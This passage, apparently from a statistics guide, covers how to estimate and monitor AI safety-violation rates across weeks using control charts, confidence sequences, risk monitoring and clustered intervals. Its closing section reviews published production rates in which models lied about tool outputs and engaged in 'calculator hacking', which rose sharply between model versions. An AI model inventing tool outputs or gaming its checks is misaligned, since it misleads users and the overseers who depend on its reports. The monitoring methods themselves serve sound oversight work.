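The two charts disagree about week 5 because the p-chart's limits allow only for sampling error, while the p′-chart's limits also allow for the usual changes from week to week. The dispersion test showed that sampling error alone does not explain the variation across these eight weeks. In the slides *Improved Control Charts for Attributes* (2006), Laney classes this extra variation as "common cause", meaning part of the ordinary operation of the process.

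That classification is an assumption. If a faulty update caused the spike in week 5, the p′-chart's limits were calculated from data that include the kind of fault the chart is supposed to detect. The spike produces two large moving ranges, one on the way up and one on the way down, which together make up 38 of the total of 86. The table shows how the upper limit for a sample of 5,000 depends on the weeks used to set it.

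| How the limits are set | Upper limit, in violations | Alarm for week 5 (52 violations)? |
|---|---|---|
| p-chart, all eight weeks | 46.4 | Yes |
| p′-chart, all eight weeks | 62.7 | No |
| p′-chart, weeks 1 to 4 only | 52.2 | No |
| p′-chart without week 5, dropping both of its moving ranges | 52.4 | No |
| p′-chart without week 5, comparing week 4 with week 6 | 49.9 | Yes |

Week 5 is a borderline case when its limit is calculated without it. With seven moving ranges, σ_z has a standard error of about a third of its value, so even the limit from all eight weeks could easily have been anywhere from 1.0% to 1.5%. *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* (2023) is about how the chart performs when its parameters come from an initial batch of data, and Laney's slides end with a call for more research.

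The R package qicharts2, which *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* uses, screens out extreme moving ranges by default to keep faults from affecting the limits. The usual cut-off is 3.27 times the average moving range, or about 40 violations here. The largest moving range is only 21, so screening would not change the limits.

A chart with wider limits can still detect some faults. Minitab's documentation page *Overview for Laney P' Chart* gives an example in which 0.88% of radiology patients need a repeat scan. The data vary more than binomial counts do, but the p′-chart still flags one of the samples. The p′-chart can also raise false alarms when weekly rates are skewed. With the log-odds distribution fitted to the running data in the previous section, about 1% of ordinary weeks would exceed 1.25%, giving about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

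The team may be able to tell whether week 5 was a fault by investigating, but not from a chart alone. Reading the 52 flagged conversations and checking the release log takes little time, so crossing the p-chart's limit is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. The p′-chart's limit suits more disruptive responses, such as reversing an update. As with the long-run rate, the team should leave week 5 out of future calculations only if engineers have found and fixed a specific cause that is unlikely to recur.

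### Intervals that are valid at every look

With a control chart, the team judges one week at a time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, each computed from all the data so far. With a 95% sequence, the chance that any interval ever misses its target is at most 5%, no matter how often the team looks or why it stops.

GLIDE's *Monitors*, part of the documentation for a Python library, explains how to build such a sequence by imagining a gambler. Let Zᵢ be 1 if graded conversation i is a violation and 0 if it isn't, and let pᵢ be the probability of a violation, which can differ for every conversation. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that there will be more violations than expected. If β, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bets, the wealth after N conversations is

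W(β) = exp[β · Σ(Zᵢ − pᵢ) − ψ(β) · V]

where ψ(β) = −ln(1 − β) − β and V = Σ(Zᵢ − cᵢ)². Each cᵢ is a guess at Zᵢ made before anyone grades the conversation, usually the average so far. V measures how noisy the data are, and the term ψ(β)V is large enough that the wealth cannot grow on average.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 has at most a δ probability of being 1/δ or more at any one time. Ville's inequality extends this bound to the whole history of the bets, so the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is also at most δ. With δ = 2.5%, the gambler has at most a 2.5% chance of ever turning one unit into 40.

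The best value of β depends on the unknown rates, so the method averages W(β) over all values from 0 to 1. The boundary u(V) is the excess of violations, Σ(Zᵢ − pᵢ), at which this average wealth reaches 1/δ. The lower limit for the rate is then

p̂ − u(V)/N

and betting in the other direction gives the upper limit, p̂ + u(V)/N. This type of bound comes from work by Steven Howard and colleagues published in 2021.

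For the running data, V is about 239 and u(V) is about 56 violations. Dividing u(V) by 40,000 gives a margin of 0.14 percentage points, so the interval after eight weeks is 0.46% to 0.74%, compared with 0.53% to 0.68% for the pooled binomial interval. If the observed rate stayed at 0.60% for a year, the confidence sequence would narrow to ±0.056 points and the binomial interval to ±0.030. Being able to check the rate at any time therefore makes the interval a little less than twice as wide.

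### What the sequence covers when the rate drifts

The formula depends on the probabilities pᵢ only through their sum, so the confidence sequence covers their average, Σpᵢ/N, even if they change from week to week. This is the average over the period measured so far, so it can change with each look. The sequence is not guaranteed to cover the long-run rate. At eight weeks it is narrower than the t-interval for that rate, 0.42% to 0.78%, even though the t-interval is valid for only one look.

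Podkopaev and Ramdas explain that another popular type of confidence sequence, based on adaptive betting, doesn't allow for drift because it requires all observations to share one mean. It was generally tighter than Howard's bound only in small samples, so a team loses little by using Howard's bound, which allows drift.

A third type relies on large samples. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (Waudby-Smith and colleagues, 2021) develops a version of the ordinary normal-approximation interval that remains valid when the data are checked repeatedly. It also covers the running average of means that change over time. According to a review, *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), it requires only slightly more than a finite variance. But its guarantee is approximate and holds only once enough data have accumulated, so a bound with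 an exact guarantee is safer for rare violations.

For rare violations, the exact bound also has to treat each conversation as an observation. GLIDE's monitor instead treats the estimated rate for a whole batch, such as a week, as a single observation that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If every weekly rate were identical, V would be close to zero, but u(V) would still be about 4.5 at a 5% risk of error. After 52 weeks, the lower limit would be 4.5/52, or 8.7 percentage points, below the observed rate. That gap may be acceptable for a problem that affects 30% of conversations, but it makes the limit useless for one that affects 0.60%.

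### Alarms for harmful changes

A dispersion test or a control chart can react to any change, including an improvement. Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted an alarm only when a deployed model had become worse by an amount that matters. Their method, the origin of what later papers call risk tracking or risk monitoring, starts with a baseline sample collected before deployment. It raises an alarm when

lower limit for the running average > upper limit for the baseline rate + tolerance

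If each limit has a 2.5% risk of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. A team can also replace the right-hand side with a fixed threshold.

They tested the method on a classifier of handwritten digits and set the tolerance at a 10% increase in errors. Of the distortions they applied to the images, only moving the digits consistently raised an alarm, though it would probably trouble people the least. In a simulation of gradual drift, the mix of cases changed after every 200 observations, and the method consistently detected the harmful rise in the running average.

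The method needs reliable labels, which usually means paying people. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add cheap machine labels to a small number of human ones. At each step they estimate the rate as

human rate + η · (machine rate on other items − machine rate on the human-labelled items)

Here η controls how much the estimate relies on the machine's labels. If the machine labels too many items as errors, it does so in both terms in brackets, so the bias cancels on average. The false-alarm guarantee therefore holds however bad the machine's labels are, as long as the method chooses η using only earlier data.

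In their experiments, each step had one human label and 15 machine labels. On an image task, the true running average crossed the threshold at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with machine labels and step 800 without them. They also monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions that became harder from step 200. The running average crossed the threshold at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with machine labels and step 530 without them. Machine labels shortened the delay by a fifth in the first task and by about an eighth in the second.

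Better machine labels shortened the wait more. With an adaptive η, the average alarm on the question-answering task came at step 509 with labels from a 3-billion-parameter model and at step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1. These experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a team that wanted a 5% chance would have to wait longer.

The benefit could be smaller for rare violations, because the combined estimate can fall anywhere between −η and 1 + η and the bound has to allow for this wider range. Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula for the delay shows the effect. With a true rate of 1.2%, a threshold of 0.80%, a 5% risk of error and the best bet size for each method, human labels alone would raise an alarm after about 5,400 labels. If 15 machine labels accompany each human one, from a grader that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 0.4% of acceptable conversations,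 the alarm takes about 5,500 human labels with η = 1. With η = 0.5 it takes about 4,100, a quarter fewer than with human labels alone.

### How a long history delays alarms

The running average weights every week equally, so after a year, one bad week raises it by only 1/52 of that week's excess. A week like week 5, at 1.04% instead of 0.60%, would raise it by less than 0.01 percentage points. The sequence would still be correct, because its target would barely have moved, but it would be useless for detecting the bad week.

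Lasting changes also take a long time to show up in the running average. Suppose the rate is 0.60% for a year and then doubles to 1.2%, and the team has set a threshold of 0.80% for the running average. The running average takes 26 weeks after the change to reach the threshold, and its lower confidence limit takes about 38 weeks to exceed it. A confidence sequence started in the week of the change would raise an alarm after about two weeks.

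GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an AI assistant with a hallucination rate of 28% and an alarm threshold of 30%. Each week an AI grader labels 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. When the rate stayed constant for 50 weeks, ordinary weekly intervals raised false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the confidence sequence raised none.

In a second run, the true rate climbed after week 15 until it reached 63%. The sequence raised its alarm in week 38, 20 weeks after the true rate passed 30%, and by then the true rate was about 55%. The running average did not pass 30% until week 25. The sequence was this slow even at 70% confidence, which allows a 30% chance of a false alarm. The weekly intervals first raised an alarm in week 10, before any drift had begun.

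### Restarting the sequence

Restarting the sequence at regular intervals limits how much old data it includes. Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, tested this in the preprint *Pay Only for Disagreement* on the difference in error rates between an old and a new version of a model. Balachandran replayed 429 data streams under each of two kinds of artificial drift and restarted the sequence every 2,000 observations. The table shows how often a nominal 95% sequence missed its target.

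| Drift | Never restarted | Restarted every 2,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Sudden bursts | 15.6% | 6.5% |

The test scored Balachandran's sequence against a running average that moved as the rate drifted. When the rate drifts, the sequence's guarantee instead covers a weighted average in which later observations generally count for less, because the method reduces its bets over time. The first column therefore doesn't show that the guarantee failed. Howard's bound covers the plain average, so it would not have this problem.

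The columns also appear to measure misses differently. The unrestarted figures are the share of streams with at least one miss, while the restarted figures are the share of windows missed, with 20 windows per stream. The difference hardly matters under smooth drift, because 0.01% of 8,580 windows is about one miss. Under bursts, 6.5% is about 560 missed windows, or 1.3 per stream on average. The share of streams with at least one miss could then be anywhere from 6.5% to 100%, depending on how the misses clustered, so the test does not show that restarting helped.

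Restarting also brings back the original problem in a milder form. A team that restarts every four weeks has 13 sequences a year, and if each has a 5% risk of error, the chance of at least one error in the year could be as high as 49%. Dividing the 5% among the 13 sequences keeps the risk for the whole year to at most 5%. In the running data, this would widen the interval at the end of a four-week window from about ±0.20 to ±0.25 percentage points.

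Fixed restart dates can still split a change between two windows. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe an alternative in which a new test starts at every time point and any test can raise the alarm. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. With weekly starts and δ = 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 weeks. Guaranteeing an average of at least five years would require a δ of about 0.4%.

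## How these intervals compare with binomial ones, and what to report

The methods described so far produce several intervals from the same 240 violations. The widest is about seven times as wide as the narrowest, mainly because the intervals describe different rates.

### The running example in one table

| Rate | Method | 95% interval | Width relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over weeks 1 to 8 | Binomial, Wilson | 0.53% to 0.68% | 1 |
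| Average so far, valid at every look | Confidence sequence | 0.46% to 0.74% | 1.8 |
| Long-run rate | t-interval on weekly rates | 0.42% to 0.78% | 2.4 |
| Week 8 | Binomial, Wilson, week 8 only | 0.49% to 0.95% | 3.0 |
| Next week's underlying rate | Prediction interval, logit scale | 0.27% to 1.19% | 6.1 |
| Next week's observed rate in a sample of 5,000 | Prediction interval, logit scale | 0.24% to 1.34% | 7.2 |

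The interval for the long-run rate and the two forecasts assume a stable process, but the other three intervals need no assumption about how the rate drifts.

The long-run interval is 2.4 times as wide as the pooled binomial one because the variation between weeks multiplies the standard error by 1.98 (√φ) and the t percentile widens the interval by another factor of 1.21.

Using the first row to answer a question that another row covers causes problems. For example, if the underlying rate varies from week to week as much as the running data suggest, a pooled binomial interval has only about a 29% chance of containing next week's rate.

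### How often the binomial interval misses the long-run rate

The coverage of the binomial interval for the long-run rate depends only on φ, as long as the weeks are independent and the pooled estimate is roughly normal. The true standard error is √φ times the binomial one. An interval that extends 1.96 binomial standard errors either side of the estimate therefore extends only 1.96/√φ true standard errors, and its coverage is

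P(|Z| < 1.96/√φ)

where Z is a standard normal variable. If φ is 2, the interval extends 1.39 true standard errors and covers the long-run rate 83% of the time. Coverage falls to 67% if φ is 4 and to 46% if φ is 10. In the running data φ is 3.9, which gives 68%, but eight weeks are compatible with a φ anywhere from 1.7 to 16, so the coverage could be as high as 87% or as low as 38%.

Grading more conversations each week makes the binomial interval's coverage worse. The table assumes eight weeks, a long-run rate of 0.60%, and the τ of 0.19 percentage points estimated earlier. The correct margin treats φ as known.

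| Labels per week | φ | Binomial margin, in points | Correct margin, in points | Coverage of the binomial interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.3 | ±0.24 | ±0.27 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±0.17 | ±0.21 | 88% |
| 5,000 | 3.9 | ±0.08 | ±0.15 | 68% |
| 20,000 | 12.7 | ±0.04 | ±0.14 | 42% |
| 100,000 | 59.7 | ±0.02 | ±0.13 | 20% |

As sample sizes grow, the binomial margin keeps shrinking while the correct margin levels off. A developer with a large grading budget is therefore more likely to publish a misleading interval than one with a small budget.

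Measuring for more weeks doesn't improve coverage either. It reduces the true and binomial standard errors by the same proportion, so after a year the binomial interval would still cover the long-run rate only 68% of the time. If neighbouring weeks' rates had a correlation of 0.5, coverage would be about 46%.

The same error affects comparisons between models. Suppose two models have the same long-run rate, and a developer measures each over a different eight weeks with φ at 3.9. A binomial test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 32% of the time. Running both models in the same weeks on randomly divided traffic avoids much of this error, because drift that affects both models cancels out.

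### Simulations of intervals that ignore groups

Simulations agree well with the coverage formula. Qiu drew sets of 100 maths problems from fewer and fewer templates and recorded how often an ordinary 95% interval contained the score on the full pool of problems. The average width of the interval hardly changed, but its coverage fell from 99% with 100 templates to 92% with 50, 69% with 20 and 51% with 10. The formula, which divides the interval's half-width by the actual standard deviation of the scores, predicts 92%, 70% and 54% for 50, 20 and 10 templates.

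*Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides a second check. It combines machine and human labels for frames from broadcasts, where frames from the same broadcast resemble one another. Intervals that treated the frames as independent were one-sixth to one-third as wide as intervals that accounted for this similarity. For the narrower intervals, the formula predicts coverage of 26% to 49%, and measured coverage was 25% to 54%.

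Widening an interval to account for drift does not correct for a biased grader. In the same simulations, intervals that used the average of the machine labels and ignored the human ones had only about 20% coverage, even when they allowed for dependence within broadcasts.

### Corrections when there are few groups

A method that accounts for clustering can still give intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, the corrected intervals covered the true value 93% to 95% of the time in every setting except one with few labelled clusters, where coverage fell to 88%. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that corrected intervals reached 95% coverage, but its simulations split 10,000 responses into clusters of at most 100, so there were always at least 100 clusters.

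Bowyer and colleagues tested much smaller data sets. They drew 100 values of a model's overall accuracy θ uniformly between 0 and 1. For each value, they simulated 200 benchmarks at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Within a benchmark, they drew the accuracy on each task from the beta distribution described earlier, in which d sets how similar the tasks are.

The comparison covered normal-approximation, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, each with and without accounting for tasks, and the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which ignore tasks. Only the Bayesian interval that accounted for tasks had the right coverage at every benchmark size. The normal approximation's coverage was too low on small benchmarks, even with clustered standard errors.

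This result favours the Bayesian method partly because the analysis assumed the same distributions that generated the data, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions for θ and several fixed values, and the method still did well. But in the runs with fixed values, d still came from the distribution that the analysis assumed, and under that distribution, tasks differ far more than weeks do in the running data. The comparison also left out the t-interval on group averages, the simplest alternative for weekly data.

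Medical statisticians have tested this kind of interval extensively, because many of their reviews combine only a few studies. In *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014) concluded that the t-based Hartung–Knapp method considerably outperforms the standard DerSimonian–Laird method. If weekly rates are normally distributed and the windows are equal in size, the standard interval, which extends 1.96 estimated standard errors either side of the estimate, covers the long-run rate about 91% of the time with eight windows, 86% with four and 81% with three.

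The t-based interval restores the coverage, but it can be too wide to use. Seide, Röver and Friede (2019), in *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, simulated reviews of 2, 3, 5 and 10 studies, repeating each scenario 2,000 times. When the studies truly differed, intervals based on the normal distribution mostly contained the true value too rarely, especially if the studies were of unequal size. The adjusted t-based intervals had better coverage but were sometimes "inconclusively wide". Bayesian intervals were usually considerably narrower than the adjusted ones, and had better coverage than the normal ones except in some cases where the studies differed very widely.

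Those Bayesian intervals used half-normal priors for τ, with scale parameters of 0.5 and 1.0 on a logarithmic scale. The running data give a τ of 0.29 on the log-odds scale, well within the range such priors allow. But the lowest event rate in the simulations was 10%, so they provide little evidence about samples with only a few violations.

### From groups of questions to weeks

The variance of grouped data is calculated the same way whether the groups are benchmark questions or weeks, though group sizes and correlations can be very different. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times. Runs on the same problem usually agreed, with a median correlation of 0.744. For five runs per problem, the variance factor is 1 + 4 × 0.744, or 4.0. The running data have nearly the same factor, 3.9, because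 each week has 5,000 conversations, even though the correlation is only 0.0006.

Zhou and colleagues found that a binomial interval for the pooled runs was about 2.05 times too narrow when used to generalise to new problems. By the coverage formula, such an interval would contain its target about 66% of the time. With corrected intervals, they could not distinguish between the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

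The same binomial interval was about 1.96 times too wide for the average over the problems actually tested. Binomial intervals are also too wide for any other fixed prompt set in which most prompts always give the same result. This does not apply to weeks, because their violation rates are all close together.

Simulations that draw groups independently also cannot show how well a method works when weeks are correlated or a new model is released. Weekly data are not a random sample, but benchmarks often share this weakness. For example, Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems on a programming site, and they call it an idealisation to treat these as a sample from a larger population.

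### The case for the binomial interval

The binomial interval is the right choice for the average over the measured weeks. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) argues that the need for an adjustment depends on how the data were collected. When researchers sample groups and then units within them, the adjustment is justified because the population contains groups that are missing from the sample. A developer who has graded random samples from all eight weeks and wants the average for those weeks has no missing weeks to allow for, so widening the interval would overstate the uncertainty.

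The binomial interval also needs no model of drift. Anyone can recompute it from the event count and the sample size, and it does not depend on whether week 5's result came from a fault or was just an ordinary bad week.

With three or four windows, the alternatives are often unstable. In the first three weeks of the running data, the t-interval is 0.43% ± 0.21 points. In weeks 3 to 5 it is 0.70% ± 0.84 points, which is four times as wide and includes negative rates. The binomial margins for the same periods are ±0.11 and ±0.13 points. A developer who had only weeks 3 to 5 would learn almost nothing about the long-run rate from the t-interval, but could still use the binomial interval to estimate the rate in those weeks quite precisely.

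For rare harms, the binomial interval can be adequate even for the long-run rate, provided the relative drift is small. With 1.5 expected violations a week and a relative drift of 0.31, φ is 1.15 and the coverage formula gives 93%. With a relative drift of 1, the formula gives 79%, and a short series can't show how large the drift is.

Keeping the mix of prompts constant can also remove some excess variation. Qiu drew maths problems from 12 of 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, so the mix changed from one draw to the next, and ordinary intervals covered their target only 58% of the time. When every draw had the same mix, coverage was 99%. If a chatbot's rate varies mainly because the mix of topics in its traffic changes, adjusting each week to a standard mix may likewise bring φ close to 1, but the adjusted rate then describes the standard mix instead of the actual traffic.

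### The case for wider bands

The main argument for a wider interval is that people rarely want a safety rate only as a historical record. A customer deciding whether to deploy a model next month will probably apply the published interval to that month, however carefully the developer explains what it covers.

Applying either the wider interval or the binomial interval to future weeks requires an assumption about those weeks that nobody can check in advance. The binomial interval implicitly assumes zero drift, and an imperfect estimate of the drift is better than that assumption.

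The sensible policy is to always publish the binomial interval for the measured period, and to add a long-run interval and a forecast when there are at least five or so windows and the system is likely to stay much the same. With fewer windows, the developer can list the weekly counts and say there are too few to support a forecast. If a headline or chart has room for only one interval and readers will use it to choose a model, it should be the long-run interval.

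### A model report

Suppose that the developer in the running example used one version of the grader throughout, edited the system prompt in weeks 3 and 6, and never found a cause for the spike in week 5. Its report could read:

> In weeks 1 to 8, the grader marked 240 of 40,000 randomly sampled conversations (5,000 a week) as violations, a rate of 0.60%. The 95% Wilson interval for the average rate over these weeks is 0.53% to 0.68%. The weekly counts were 20, 26, 18, 35, 52, 31, 24 and 34, which vary more than sampling error explains (dispersion ratio 3.9, p = 0.0003). If future weeks resemble these eight, the 95% interval for the long-run rate is 0.42% to 0.78% (t-interval on weekly rates), and the 95% range for next week's rate is 0.27% to 1.19% (logit scale). The grader version stayed the same, but the system prompt changed in weeks 3 and 6. The cause of the high count in week 5 is unknown.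 The developer chose these methods in advance and analysed the data once, after week 8. The intervals do not account for grader errors.

The weekly counts are the most useful part for outside readers, who can use them to recalculate every interval in the report if they reject the stable-process assumption or prefer another method.

### Judging published error bars

The same items also help in judging other people's figures. The table applies them to the production rates Williams and colleagues published for OpenAI's models.

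| What to check | Answer for the OpenAI study |
|---|---|
| Which rate is the target? | The average over each sampling period, in filtered ChatGPT traffic |
| What are the window dates and sizes? | Two weeks and about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4; four to 14 weeks and about 200,000 conversations for each earlier model |
| How many violations does a window contain? | For GPT-5.4, the rates imply about 15 to 2,260, depending on the category |
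| Does the study give φ or τ? | No, but it plots weekly rates for three models and summarises the ratios between weeks |
| Did the grader stay the same? | Yes, GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions |
| Which changes occurred during the period? | System-prompt updates and other adjustments, without dates |
| What method produced the error bars? | One binomial standard error either side |
| How many times did anyone look? | For GPT-5.4, the team registered its plan and first inspected the results on 21 April 2026, after the period had ended |

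Williams and colleagues mainly wanted to compare forecasts with the rates observed in a stated period, and binomial error bars are appropriate for those rates. They do not present the error bars as 95% intervals or as ranges for a long-run rate.

The error bars on the forecasts call for more caution, because they too reflect only sampling error. The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which no binomial formula accounts for.

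Error bars used to compare models need to account for drift. Disallowed sexual content rose from 88.7 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 110.2 with GPT-5.4. That difference is about 2.8 binomial standard errors, so users very probably saw a higher rate in the second period. But GPT-5.4's figure covers only two weeks. If weekly rates had a relative drift of 10%, the difference would be about 1.9 standard errors, and with the 31% drift in the running data it would be 0.8. The figures are therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.4 has a higher long-run rate.

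Larger changes are more convincing. The rate of lying about tools (misstating or inventing a tool's output) rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000 between the same two models. Even with a relative drift of 31%, the difference is about three standard errors.

Publishing counts would also make mistakes easier to catch. The registered plan listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 because of a transcription error, and the team later corrected the rate to 267.7. The gap is about 17 binomial standard errors.
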